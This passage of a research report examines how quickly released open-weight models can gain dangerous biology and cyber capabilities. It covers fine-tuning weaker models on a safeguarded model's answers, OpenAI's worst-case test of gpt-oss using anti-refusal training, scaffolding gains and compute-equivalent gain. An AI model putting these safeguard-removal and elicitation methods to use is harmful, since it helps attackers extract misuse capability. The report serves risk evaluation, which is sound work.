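GovAI thinks Evo 2 most likely poses little risk now, even after such fine-tuning, because other public models already do better on some tasks relevant to misuse. Predicting a sequence is also far from designing a working virus, let alone making one. GovAI worries that a more capable model might one day depend on the same safeguard.

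Lukosiute had the machine-learning skill of the small team described earlier, a budget within the hobbyist's reach, and no subject expertise. Someone who also lacked her engineering experience might have needed much longer to rent the right machine and restart the failed run.

### Learning from a stronger model

An actor who has no expert to write training examples can try to get them from a better model, as the Stanford group did when it trained LLaMA on answers from an OpenAI model. Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs*, found that weaker open-weight models improved at harmful tasks after training on a stronger model's answers, even though the stronger model's safeguards were active. They measured the share of the gap that the training closed:

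share recovered = (*F* − *W*) / (*S* − *W*),

where *W* is the weaker model's score before training, *F* its score afterwards, and *S* the score of the stronger model without restrictions. If the weaker model went from 20 to 40 and the stronger one scored 70, the share would be 40%.

For Llama 3.3 70B learning from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the share was about 39%. Kaunismaa and colleagues started from a version of Llama that no longer refused, so the gain did not come from removing refusals. They also used baselines to check whether an actor could have done as well with only the weaker model or the internet.

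The gain increased with the capability of the teacher and the amount of training data. An open-weight model's potential can therefore grow after its release without any new technique, as the closed models that can teach it improve. Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, so the 39% may understate what a current teacher could add to the same model. Training on unrestricted data still worked better, which suggests that the safeguards reduced the gain but didn't prevent it.

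The score measures useful help only approximately, so recovering 39% of a gap in scores doesn't mean that a user would be 39% of the way to succeeding. Kaunismaa and colleagues used eight tasks and had another AI model grade the answers. The grader's choice of the better answer matched human experts' choice 88% of the time, but when the researchers planted mistakes in good answers, it lowered the score only about half the time.

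Kaunismaa and colleagues call the process elicitation, but it may also have added knowledge. Under Li and Liu's definition, the process is elicitation only if Llama could already have produced the better answers within a realistic number of attempts. Measuring excess description length, described earlier, could help settle whether the process added knowledge.

### Whether data is the real bottleneck

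Nearly all of these experiments began with suitable data already available. O'Brien and colleagues think obtaining good data may become the main obstacle for an attacker. They note that the WMDP datasets and tests reportedly cost over $200,000 to make, even though they contain a fairly harmless substitute for dangerous material. That cost is about 4,000 times the $50 that Maiwald and colleagues estimate for a training run.

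GovAI gives a more extreme example. AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, probably cost around $1 million to train at 2021 prices, and might cost as little as $50,000 on current hardware. It learned from the Protein Data Bank, a collection of protein structures that scientists built over decades for about $12 billion. The data therefore cost about 12,000 times as much as the original training. Cheaper chips and better coding agents reduce the cost of training but do little to reduce the cost of experiments.

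But the high cost of creating data slows an actor down only if the data is secret or nobody has produced it yet. The Protein Data Bank is free to use, so the $12 billion cost of creating it was no obstacle to the next developer. GovAI itself mentions that three graduate students at MIT took four months to build Boltz-1, which matches the accuracy of AlphaFold 3. O'Brien and colleagues ran their attack on WMDP documents that other people had paid to compile. In the Evo 2 case, the earlier researchers had deliberately withheld their dataset, but the agent assembled a similar one from public sources during the weekend.

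An estimate should therefore specify what state the data is in. If a suitable dataset is ready to download, a small team might add the knowledge in days. If the facts are public but scattered through papers and their appendices, collecting them might take weeks, though GovAI expects agents to become useful for this too. If specialists have to write the material, the work could take months, and O'Brien and colleagues suggest it could cost tens of thousands of dollars. If the answers require new experiments, it could take years. These times are rough judgements, since nobody has measured them for a dangerous capability.

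Nobody knows how much data a dangerous capability requires. GovAI quotes Halstead's warning that models trained with little data and computing power might still provide significant help with narrow tasks. O'Brien and colleagues say that researchers don't yet understand how the effort put into a dataset affects what a model gains from it. A small set of excellent examples might help a model more than a large collection of papers.

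The supply of data is also growing as drug companies and research funders pay for large new biological datasets. These are mostly for beneficial purposes, but some could also have harmful uses. GovAI considers data a potentially strong bottleneck but stresses that this is uncertain and probably varies between biological problems. If the missing data exists only in private records, an actor's chance of success may stay close to zero for years, then rise within days of someone publishing the records.

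## A full worst-case test: OpenAI's gpt-oss

Most of the experiments described so far made one kind of change to a model. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, five of its researchers tried to make the model as dangerous as they could by removing its refusals and then training it further in biology or hacking. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) call this malicious fine-tuning (MFT) in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They point out that developers of earlier open-weight models, such as Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3, had estimated harm by reporting how often the released model refused unsafe requests, even though a determined attacker would alter the model first.

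The study covered biology and cybersecurity, two of the three kinds of dangerous capability that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks. It left out the third, AI self-improvement, because Wallace and colleagues thought gpt-oss was far below the High threshold for it and doubted that a little more training would change that. They published only an outline of their methods and kept the altered models private.

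### The assumed adversary

Wallace and colleagues imagine an attacker with technical expertise, good reinforcement learning software, the ability to collect data in the dangerous field, and a computing budget of, for example, seven figures in US dollars. This attacker can do a lot of further training but lacks the expertise and computing power to build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. The funded programme is the most similar of the actors described earlier.

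Seven figures means anything from $1 million to just under $10 million. At the rental price assumed earlier, the chip time for the original training of gpt-oss cost a little over $5 million, so an attacker near the top of that range could have paid for it too. But he would have lacked the staff, the data and the money for the experiments that come before a successful run. This attacker therefore differs from OpenAI more in skill than in ability to pay for computing.

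The budget is only an assumption. Wallace and colleagues don't report what they spent, so a reader can't tell whether the training cost $50,000 or $5 million.

They also note that putting together some of their biology data probably took more expertise than a novice has. OpenAI's High threshold for biology is about help to novices, but a novice wouldn't have to modify the model themselves and could instead download one that experts had trained.

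### Two kinds of training and two questions

OpenAI began with anti-refusal training, a round of RL that rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. This cut refusals to nearly 0%. With mild adjustment of the settings, the model kept its score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions.

The second kind of training aimed to improve the model's ability in a specific field. For biology, the researchers trained the model to use a web browser, with public and in-house question sets, exercises in finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, and general browsing tasks. For cybersecurity, they gave it a terminal and hacking exercises. They used a near-final version of the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, at its highest reasoning setting. Because OpenAI had already trained it extensively with RL, the researchers expected improvements in particular areas but no dramatic change in general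 ability.

Wallace and colleagues asked how capable gpt-oss was compared with existing models, and whether its release would advance what anyone could do in biology or hacking. They also asked how much stronger elicitation could add, and how easily someone else could carry it out after the release. The study covers this last question, which concerns the time, money and skill needed, the least.

The open-weight comparison models were DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, all from Chinese companies. The researchers also used Perplexity Deep Research, a search product apparently built on DeepSeek R1, to estimate what a browser could add to an open model. The closed model was OpenAI's o3. In biology they used a helpful-only version of it, to approximate what an attacker could get by tricking o3 or by splitting a harmful question into innocent parts. In cybersecurity they used the ordinary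 version, which refused only 0.7% of the time.

### Results in biology

OpenAI compared the models with experts on four main tests. The expert scores below come from the study and OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss.

| Test | Task | Expert score | Fine-tuned gpt-oss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form biorisk questions | Written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat | About 20% | Above |
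| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | Multiple-choice questions on things specialists rarely write down | 63% (80th percentile), 80% (consensus) | Between the two |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | Finding the mistake in a published laboratory procedure | 42% (median), 54% (consensus) | Below both |
| TroubleshootingBench | Finding the mistake in an unpublished procedure | 36.4% (80th percentile) | Below |

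The consensus is the score of the experts' most common answers, which can be harder to beat than a typical expert's score. Wallace and colleagues describe the 54% on ProtocolQA as the 80th percentile of experts, but it is the consensus in the model card.

The fine-tuned model was good at answering questions about biology but below expert level at working out why an experiment had failed. Wallace and colleagues had seen this weakness in early trials and built training exercises to fix it, so the poor result is more informative than if they had neglected the skill. But it doesn't show how much a larger or better set of exercises would have helped.

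The fine-tuned model scored one point higher than o3 on tacit knowledge and lower on the other three tests. In the model card, o3 is ahead on tacit knowledge as well, possibly because that evaluation used the release version of gpt-oss. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High in biology.

The comparison with other open models was closer. The fine-tuned gpt-oss was about level with Kimi K2 on tacit knowledge, slightly better than DeepSeek on ProtocolQA, and not clearly different from any of its three rivals on the long-form questions. On TroubleshootingBench it beat all three by a statistically significant margin, but so did gpt-oss before the extra training. Releasing gpt-oss may therefore have made open models more capable at that kind of task, even without fine-tuning. TroubleshootingBench has only 52 questions, so each answer is worth almost two percentage points, and its expert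 score comes from only 12 people.

SecureBio ran four further tests, on human pathogens, molecular biology, virology and rare specialist knowledge. On average, the fine-tuned gpt-oss did about as well as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing. The virology test had 101 text-only questions. A model scoring near 50% on a test of that length has a margin of error of about ten points either way, so a lead of 3 to 5 points on virology alone could easily be due to chance, though the average over four tests is less affected by it. OpenAI adds that the browsing software used with DeepSeek introduced some uncertainty.

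Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out during the work, too late to be included in SecureBio's tests. OpenAI found in its own follow-up that they were competitive with the fine-tuned gpt-oss in biology. A few weeks earlier, the fine-tuned gpt-oss would have looked like a larger advance over the models already public.

Some of the improvement came from compliance and some from greater ability. The released model scored zero on the long-form questions because it always refused, so removing refusals alone produced a large jump there. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the biology gain to anti-refusal training and the browsing tool, which would mean the expensive specialist training contributed less. If they are right, actors with far less money could have achieved much of the same gain, because removing refusals takes hours or days and gpt-oss could already use a browser.

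Wallace and colleagues also checked whether holding back biology data during pre-training had made a difference. OpenAI had filtered out hazardous material and used only about half of several other biology datasets. The researchers compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model of similar general ability for which OpenAI had not halved those datasets, and gave both the same anti-refusal training. The two models did about equally well in biology. The researchers suggest this may mean that training gpt-oss on more biology text would not quickly gain an attacker much.

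That conclusion goes further than the evidence. A model that reads half of a dataset may still learn most of what it contains, especially if the same facts appear in several places. The comparison also tests the effect of halving the data and may not test the filter at all, because OpenAI reused the filter from GPT-4o and may have applied it to o4-mini too. Wallace and colleagues say that restoring the filtered documents might have produced further gains. Casper and colleagues contrast the result with more successful filtering elsewhere.

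Letting several copies of the model answer the tacit-knowledge questions and taking the most common answer didn't raise the score.

### Results in cybersecurity

Wallace and colleagues trained the cyber version on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, most at high-school or college level and some with no assigned level. They kept the professional challenges for the final test. The model could use a browser and a terminal with standard security tools, but the researchers blocked websites that contained solutions.

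A challenge counted as solved if any of 12 attempts succeeded. On the professional set, the trained model scored slightly higher than the original, but the difference was within the error bars. According to OpenAI's model card, the trained model scored three points below o3.

The researchers also used five cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an attacker has to link several steps into a complete operation. Four were easy and one was of medium difficulty. Every model scored 0% without hints. Wallace and colleagues imply that hints led to some successes, but according to the model card, no model solved a scenario even with them. OpenAI ran 30 trials on each range. By the 3/*n* rule from the section on elicitation, 30 failures in a row are still compatible with a success rate of up to about 10%, so the results show that the models were unreliable on a given range but don't rule out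 occasional success.

Two other methods did no better than RL, and neither added more than four percentage points. In one, the researchers trained the model to imitate successful solutions from a predecessor of o3, and in the other, they had it propose several next steps and choose the best.

### The estimate of 367 attempts

An attacker can also just keep trying. To estimate how far that would go, Wallace and colleagues fitted a curve to the share of professional challenges solved within *k* attempts:

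share solved = 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*k*^*α*).

Here *p* is the success rate on one attempt. An *α* of 1 means the attempts are independent, and a smaller *α* means later attempts tend to repeat earlier failures, so each adds less to the chance of success. The fitted curve reached 75% at 367 attempts.

They don't give the fitted values, but a hypothetical example shows how strongly *α* matters. With a 20% success rate and independent attempts, it would take seven attempts to pass 75%. For it to take 367, *α* would have to be about 0.31, and doubling the number of attempts would then help only as much as making 24% more independent attempts.

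The estimate is very uncertain. The model card describes 16 runs per challenge, and if the curve is based on those, 367 is about 23 times as many runs as the data covers. The formula also assumes that the model would eventually solve every challenge. If it could never solve 30% of them, it would not reach 75%.

Even if the figure is right, 367 attempts may not take long. If each attempt took an hour on one H100, all 367 would cost about $920 at $2.50 an hour, and 16 chips would finish them in 23 hours. Wallace and colleagues think so many attempts would still deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

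### Why the cyber training achieved so little

The gains that mattered most in biology were mostly unavailable in cybersecurity. The original gpt-oss never refused a cybersecurity task, so there were no refusals to remove.

Browsing didn't help much either. According to an AI classifier that reviewed the attempts, the model didn't try to browse in 74% of them, and browsing turned up something useful only 4% of the time. The test had to block solution sites to prevent cheating. Browsing might help an attacker more, because someone exploiting a known flaw can read everything published about it.

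Wallace and colleagues also found that most failures came from wasting time on slow commands, mishandling tools, or abandoning a promising approach too early, and had little to do with hacking itself. OpenAI had already trained the model extensively to work as an agent, so the researchers weren't surprised that training on cyber exercises didn't fix these problems.

This explains why more cyber training failed, but other methods might still work. If poor time management is the obstacle, better scaffolding might remove it without any training. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their scaffolding was simple, and that other researchers have improved results with software that tracks progress and delegates tasks to subagents. Running the original and trained models with such software would test the explanation. If both improved greatly, the limit OpenAI found would be partly due to its scaffolding.

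The training data may be another reason, since it covered cryptography well but included no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. The study didn't compare a version trained on half of the challenges with one trained on all of them, which would have shown whether more data was still helping. The error bars are also several points wide, so the test could have missed a modest gain.

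### METR's review

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review its method before the release. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement and had to submit its account of the review to OpenAI for approval. METR says that the approval process didn't change its conclusions, but that at OpenAI's request it removed a reference to differences between the draft and the published paper.

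The reviewers began with a draft that contained early results for a fine-tuned o4-mini, on which OpenAI had tried out the procedure. METR then made 17 recommendations and marked six as highly urgent. By METR's account, OpenAI counted nine of the 17 as adopted, but METR's own table adds up to eight. (The model card also mentions nine, in a different count. Of 22 recommendations from all the reviewers, OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 that reviewers had called highly urgent.)

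Some of the changes were substantial. METR had noticed that o3 beat the expert baseline on three of the four biology tests then in use and fell short only on ProtocolQA, which meant that ProtocolQA alone might decide whether a model counted as High. OpenAI corrected a version of ProtocolQA that had overestimated performance and reran all the models. It also added the exercises on mistakes in laboratory procedures and created TroubleshootingBench as a second test of the same skill.

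OpenAI would consider only proposals that it could carry out within 14 business days with data it could obtain. That limit is reasonable for a company preparing a release, but an attacker who has the weights can work for a year. The limit might have excluded proposals such as commissioning a large new dataset or training the model at length on the documents that had been filtered out, and those could have the greatest effect.

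METR also asked for clear criteria for calling a model High. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, meaning ones it had set before seeing the results, but it didn't share them or explain how it had chosen them. METR counted this recommendation as only partly addressed. Outsiders can see that the fine-tuned model scored below experts on ProtocolQA, but they can't check OpenAI's conclusion that it was below High or work out how many more points would have changed that conclusion.

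The review excluded actors with more resources than the attacker OpenAI imagined. METR's example is a biology start-up that retrains gpt-oss extensively and then releases the new weights for others to build on. The start-up may mean no harm, but anyone could train its model further for malicious purposes. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, by the Chinese organisations Concordia AI and Z.AI, warns of a similar risk, in which a skilled team strips a model's safeguards and ordinary users download the result. It argues that the interaction between kinds of actor matters more than any one kind.

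### What the result can and can't establish

Wallace and colleagues tried to find the upper limit of misuse, but training a model to a certain level proves only that someone can get at least that far. A better method could always exceed the result, so tests of this kind give a higher lower bound on what attackers could extract, not the "tighter upper bounds" described in the Concordia and Z.AI framework. OpenAI's result is an upper bound only for attackers who would do no better than OpenAI did. In August 2025 that was probably nearly everyone, but it may not stay true as methods and tools improve.

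Anyone can now challenge the estimate by trying to get better performance from the public weights. A clearly better result on the same tests would show that the estimate was too low. However, the tacit-knowledge questions are private, so outsiders would have to rely on other tests.

In the comparison with rival models, Wallace and colleagues gave the malicious training only to gpt-oss, and they acknowledge that they therefore underestimated the other open models. This bias makes gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to its rivals than it was, which strengthens the conclusion that its release added little. But the test didn't show how capable DeepSeek R1 or Kimi K2 could have become with the same training, and a model that OpenAI didn't fine-tune may have been the most dangerous open model of 2025.

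The original abstract of *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* said that the results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model. In the 2026 conference version, the researchers write that the results led them to believe "the net new harm" is limited. Neither version estimates how long an attacker would need.

### What a time estimate would have needed

The study supplies some parts of the estimate defined at the start and leaves others blank.

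| Part of the estimate | What OpenAI published | What a time estimate also needs |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Full weights | – |
| Money | An assumed seven-figure budget | Actual spending, including failed runs |
| Data | Broad types and some sources | The cost and time of collecting it |
| Skill | Results from one team of specialists | Results from weaker teams |
| Threshold | High, as a general definition | The test scores that would count as High |
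| Time | Scores over the biology run, without a time scale | Days of data collection, training and testing |
| Probability | – | Repeated attempts |

Some of the missing information would have been easy to provide. Wallace and colleagues plot how scores rose during the biology training, but describe the horizontal axis only as linear in the number of steps. Labelling it in GPU-hours and dollars would have shown how capability rose with compute and spending, at least for a team as skilled as theirs. A log of calendar time would have shown how long they spent preparing data. The model card lists cost estimates as future work.

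Results for other actors would require new experiments. OpenAI could give several outside teams the model's weights, along with budgets of, say, $1,000, $30,000 and $1 million, and record their scores every week. A study with one team, even an excellent one, can't show how often such teams succeed, and a precise estimate would require quite a few teams. If three similar teams all failed, the chance of success for another like them could still be as high as 63%, at 95% confidence.

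### Tests of later open-weight models

Casper and colleagues knew of no comparable test of another leading open-weight model, but they wrote before the latest releases. These include Meta's Muse Glimmer (August 2026), a 30-billion-parameter model that can run on a home computer with a good graphics card.

Meta's *Muse Glimmer Model Card*, which Unsloth's *Muse Glimmer 30B* reproduces, reports no test of a maliciously fine-tuned version. Meta rated the model's biological and chemical risk as moderate or lower after testing its scientific knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting. It gave Muse Glimmer the same cyber rating as Muse Spark, the larger model it derives from, because Muse Glimmer is broadly weaker, and did not base the rating on separate tests.

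Meta argues that Muse Glimmer is unlikely to enable new threats because larger open models, such as Kimi K3, are more capable. This argument is convincing for attackers who can run either model, since they would choose the stronger one, but less so for hobbyists whose computers can run only small models. Meta found Muse Glimmer roughly typical of models its size, though it led on laboratory procedures. None of these comparisons shows which small model would be most capable after fine-tuning.

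Kimi K3 is a more important case. The table shows its scores alongside those of closed models in Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report*.

| Test (% correct) | Muse Glimmer (open) | Kimi K3 (open) | Muse Spark (closed) | GPT-5.4 (closed) | Gemini 3.1 Pro (closed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology | 41.5 | 58.9 | 54.4 | 51.9 | 48.0 |
| Human pathogens | 52.3 | 59.6 | 55.7 | 63.0 | 64.3 |
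| Virology | 37.0 | 48.0 | 49.7 | 49.5 | 46.9 |
| ProtocolQA | 80.2 | 81.9 | 87.3 | 77.5 | 89.9 |

Kimi K3 scores higher than GPT-5.4 on two of the four tests and lower on the other two, and the same is true against Gemini. (The ProtocolQA scores can't be compared with the expert scores given earlier, because OpenAI had rewritten the multiple-choice questions to require written answers.) When OpenAI released gpt-oss, it could argue with some reassurance that even the fine-tuned version stayed below a closed model it considered safe enough. That argument is much weaker for an open model that already matches closed ones on such tests, so a fine-tuning test would be more informative for Kimi K3 than for Muse Glimmer.

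Z.AI, which makes the open-weight model GLM-5.3, has endorsed such tests in a framework it wrote with Concordia AI. The framework describes worst-case evaluation under adversarial fine-tuning as a necessary step before an open-weight release. Z.AI and Concordia AI also ask developers to consider other tampering, such as merging models or editing their weights. The framework allows simpler evaluation for models well below the frontier, an exception that might cover Muse Glimmer.

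Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in stages. Vetted security partners first evaluated it in controlled settings. Z.AI then gave more users access through its own service, and released the weights once the safety evaluations were complete. The framework's description of this release doesn't say whether anyone fine-tuned the model to make it more dangerous. The partners could have done so only if they had access to the weights or to a training service, and the framework says that audits of open-weight models require full access.

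## Allowing for improvements made after release

OpenAI's test showed roughly how much one skilled team could increase gpt-oss's dangerous capabilities in the summer of 2025. The weights are the same today, but most of what a team would use with them has improved. Programmers have written better scaffolding and connected models to more tools. Researchers have published new training methods, and stronger models can serve as teachers. Coding agents have reduced the labour needed, as the weekend project with Evo 2 showed.

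An estimate therefore needs to state when the modification begins. Someone who starts modifying public weights in 2027 should do at least as well as someone with the same money, data and skill who started in 2025. With a closed model, the person who starts later may do worse, because the provider can strengthen its safeguards in the meantime.

### Measuring improvement in units of compute

Ten extra points on a mathematics test and ten extra points on a vocabulary test may represent very different amounts of progress. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a common unit for comparing such improvements, the compute-equivalent gain (CEG):

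CEG = *C*′ / *C*.

*C* is the compute used to train a model. An enhancement made after training, such as giving the model a calculator, then raises its score. *C*′ is the compute that would have been needed to train a model to reach the higher score without the enhancement. If the original training took 10²² FLOP and matching the new score would take 5 × 10²² FLOP, the gain, *C*′/*C*, is 5.

Their calculation for Toolformer, a language model that its developers fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine, a calendar and two other tools, shows how this works with real figures. The underlying model had 6 billion parameters and had taken 1.5 × 10²² FLOP to train. Fine-tuning took 2,000 steps, each on 128 passages of 1,024 tokens, or about 262 million tokens in total. By the formula used earlier, that is

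6 × 6 billion × 262 million ≈ 10¹⁹ FLOP,

or slightly under 0.1% of the original training. At the chip speed and price assumed earlier, it would cost about $16.

On tests of factual knowledge, mathematics and questions about dates, Toolformer beat GPT-3, which had taken 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP to train. The gain on those tests was therefore more than

(3.1 × 10²³) / (1.5 × 10²²) ≈ 20.

On other question-answering tests, Toolformer beat a model that took about seven times as much compute to train. Toolformer showed no significant improvement in translation, even though one of its tools was a translation system, so the gain there was a factor of about 1.

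The figure of 20 may be too high. The definition assumes that developers train both models as efficiently as possible, but later research suggested that GPT-3 was trained on too little text for its size. A more efficiently trained model might have matched GPT-3 with less compute, which would make the gain smaller.

### What the 2023 survey found

Davidson and colleagues made similar estimates for many other enhancements. Most had a gain above 5 on relevant tests, and many were above 20. The fine-tuning typically used less than 1% of the original training compute, and sometimes less than 0.01%. They put the compute cost of training GPT-4 at around $50 million, so 1% would be $500,000, which a funded programme could afford, and 0.01% would be $5,000, which even a small team could afford.

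The table gives some of their results. "Above" means that the enhanced model outperformed the largest ordinary model in the comparison, so the figure is a lower bound.

| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost (share of training compute) | Cost of running the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using a web browser | Above 13 on a question-answering test | 0.01% | Unchanged |
| Prompts for step-by-step reasoning | Above 9 on many tests | None | 10 times |
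| Agent scaffolding | Above 10 in programming | None | About 80 times |
| Picking the best of 100 answers with a trained checker | Above 26 in mathematics | 0.05% | 200 times |
| Learning from a larger model | About 10 on a range of tests | 2.5% | Unchanged |
| Training on the model's own checked solutions | Above 22 in programming | 0.04% | Unchanged |

An enhancement that makes each answer 200 times as expensive would ruin a company serving millions of customers, but the extra cost matters much less to someone who needs only a few good answers.

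These figures are for models from 2020 to 2023. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments but worked from scores in other people's papers, which often lacked the comparison they needed, and they didn't have high confidence in any single estimate. They also left out the cost of labour.

A gain of 20 also doesn't make a model equivalent to one trained with 20 times the compute. Extra pre-training tends to improve a model at nearly everything, whereas a calculator improves it at arithmetic. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* reports that adding a system that looks up similar passages in a database produced a gain of 43 on one text-prediction test but almost no improvement on two other tests.

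The unit doesn't work for tasks that an ordinary language model can't do at all, such as operating laboratory equipment. *C*′ has no sensible value if no amount of extra pre-training would give a model access to the equipment. Some of the most worrying improvements are of this kind, and Davidson and colleagues gave no figure for them.

It's also unclear how large the total gain is when several enhancements are combined. If two methods each have a gain of 10 and correct different mistakes, the total might approach 100. If they correct the same mistakes, it might stay at 10. In one case in the survey, fine-tuning a model on carefully cleaned scientific text gave a gain of about 5 on science and engineering tests and above 67 on mathematics. Adding voting, which takes the most common of many answers, raised those figures to above 6 and above 2,000. Since most of these numbers are lower bounds,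 the exact contribution of voting is unknown, but it seems to have been much larger in mathematics.

### What developers now do before release

In 2023 an outsider could often improve a model's performance a great deal by asking it to reason step by step. Developers now train models to do this before release, so the same request adds less.

In *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), the research organisation Epoch AI estimates that most language models used to take about 100 times as much compute in pre-training as in all later training. Around September 2024, researchers found ways to make good use of much more RL and other training after pre-training. Epoch AI estimates that these methods let a developer reach the same performance with about a tenth of the pre-training.

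Its example is a model with $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of later training. With the new methods, $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of later training would produce an equally capable model, cutting the total from $202 million to $22 million. The tenfold reduction in pre-training is a rough estimate from limited data and varies between tests. It resembles the gains in the 2023 survey, but the developer now gets it before anyone else has the model.

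Compute-equivalent gain is harder to calculate for current models. Total training compute is a poorer guide to ability than it was. Epoch AI thinks GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 was better at many useful tasks. It is also hard to find an "unenhanced" model to compare with, because every leading model already includes several enhancements.

If developers have already made the easy improvements, outsiders should find less to add, which may partly explain why OpenAI's cyber training of gpt-oss achieved so little. Consistent with this, the appendix of the 2023 survey reports smaller gains from step-by-step prompting in more recent models.

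But developers mostly train for tasks their customers pay for, so they have strong reasons to use up the available gains in programming and much less reason to do so in, say, troubleshooting virology experiments. More room for improvement may therefore remain in dangerous fields than in those where researchers usually measure it. Developers also haven't run out of methods. Epoch AI attributes OpenAI's choices for GPT-5 to shortages of time, suitable data and compute for experiments, and an outsider who keeps the weights for two years might overcome some of these shortages.

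### How much a fixed model still improves

Recent measurements suggest that scaffolding can still make a large difference, at least for smaller models. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) kept OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini fixed and had other AI models build scaffolding for it. Without scaffolding, GPT-5.4-mini scored about 0.49 out of 1 across the benchmarks. With scaffolding, it averaged 0.763 over all runs and reached 0.912 in the best run, which used scaffolding built by GPT-5.5. Every combination of builder model and programming platform gave a substantial improvement.

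The choice of builder mattered more than the choice of platform. If stronger builders keep producing better scaffolding, an old model's score could continue to rise without anyone inventing a new technique or changing its weights. A scaffold inspired by human design still did better overall than the automated ones, so there was still room to improve.

The comparison exaggerates the improvement to expect after a careful evaluation, because it starts from a model with no scaffolding. A tester who had already used good scaffolding would have started from a higher score. The 0.912 is also the best of many runs. Still, the study shows that a test of the bare model can badly underestimate the capabilities users will soon have.

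*DCAS* (2026) compared the effects of scaffolding and fine-tuning on a coding model. The fine-tuning used examples collected in Claude Code to teach the model to plan its work. The table shows the percentage of tasks the model solved in two scaffolds that were not used in training. The original model's scores were calculated from the reported gains.

| Scaffold | Original model | Fine-tuned, no plan | Fine-tuned, with its own plan |
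|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | 46.0 | 47.6 | 49.4 |
| mini-swe-agent | 35.4 | 39.2 | 42.4 |

Changing the scaffold from mini-swe-agent to OpenCode raised the original model's score by 10.6 points, more than fine-tuning did in either scaffold. In Claude Code, the fine-tuned model reached 55.8% with its own plan. Fine-tuning also helped in unfamiliar scaffolds and in a newer version of Claude Code, so someone who modifies a model today may be able to move it to better software later and benefit from both the fine-tuning and the new software.

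Stronger models may benefit less from complex scaffolding. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, suggests that success rises with the complexity of the scaffolding but levels off. It cites a deliberately minimal scaffold that reportedly solves about 74% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, when it runs a leading model. The study calls the levelling off an intuition that needs testing, and one high score with a minimal scaffold doesn't show how much a better one would have added.

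*Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Suh and Fortin, 2026) gives another, mathematical reason to expect gains to shrink eventually, in the context of coding agents that repeatedly revise their work. If a model's current quality is *V* and can't exceed some ceiling *B*, its total future gains can't exceed *B* − *V*. So if improvement continues indefinitely, the gains must shrink towards zero.

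This ceiling offers limited reassurance for a safety estimate, because nobody knows where it is for a given model and a dangerous threshold may lie well below it. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues also suspect that rewriting the scaffold can let the agent make changes it previously couldn't. In their example, an agent writes a program to test parts of its code separately, and can then check repairs it couldn't check before. Changes like this could make progress towards the ceiling speed up for a while instead of slowing steadily.

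Adding more copies of the same model has a clearer limit. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues ran 30 agents built on two models from the same developer on 55 programming tasks. On 23 of the tasks, most of the agents failed, so a majority vote would have failed too. In every round, there was at least one task that all 30 agents failed. Voting helps only when agents make different mistakes. However, an actor who can recognise a correct answer doesn't need a vote, because one success among the agents is enough.

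These studies all compare different tools at about the same date rather than following one set of weights over time, so they show that a fixed model's performance can improve but not how quickly. A better study would freeze several models on the day of their release and retest them every few months with the best tools and methods then available. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues propose a related experiment but didn't run it. It would hold a model fixed and add scaffold features one at a time, measuring both the gain from each round of revision and the number of tasks the agent can solve at least once in many attempts.

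### An attempt to forecast the gains

Eli and Joel, who worked with the risk assessment group SaferAI, tried to use the 2023 survey to forecast how the capabilities of a released or stolen model would grow as people added enhancements to it. They extended the survey's data, looked for a trend in compute-equivalent gains over time, and arrived at "very rough estimates" of the rate of improvement.

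They concluded mainly that the data were insufficient and that forecasting would require experiments. They considered two especially important. One would measure how well different enhancements combine. The other would test models on tasks relevant to dangerous capabilities, instead of assuming that performance on those tasks improves at the same rate as on an average benchmark. They described the work as preparation for those experiments and warned that it contained a lot of guesswork.

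The survey's figures would have been a weak basis for estimating a trend anyway, because they come from different tests and base models, and researchers tend to publish the enhancements that worked. A series of papers reporting successes can show that people keep finding improvements, but it may not show how much the best available system improves each year.

### Turning a forecast into a buffer and a date

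A developer still has to decide when to test again, even with a poor forecast. Davidson and colleagues recommend a safety buffer, which means applying protective measures while a model is still below the level considered dangerous. The size of the buffer and the time until the next test depend on each other. If improvements multiply a fixed model's effective compute by *g* each year, a buffer of size *B* lasts

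*t* = log *B* / log *g* years.

In a hypothetical example, a developer has just tested a closed model using the best tools available and judges that the model would need a compute-equivalent gain of 6 to reach a dangerous threshold. The developer assumes that gains compound at a steady rate but is unsure of the rate, so it assigns a probability to each of three possible rates. All the numbers in this example are invented.

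| Yearly gain | Probability assigned | Time until the gain reaches 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | 19.6 months |
| 10 | 40% | 9.3 months |
| 36 | 10% | 6 months |

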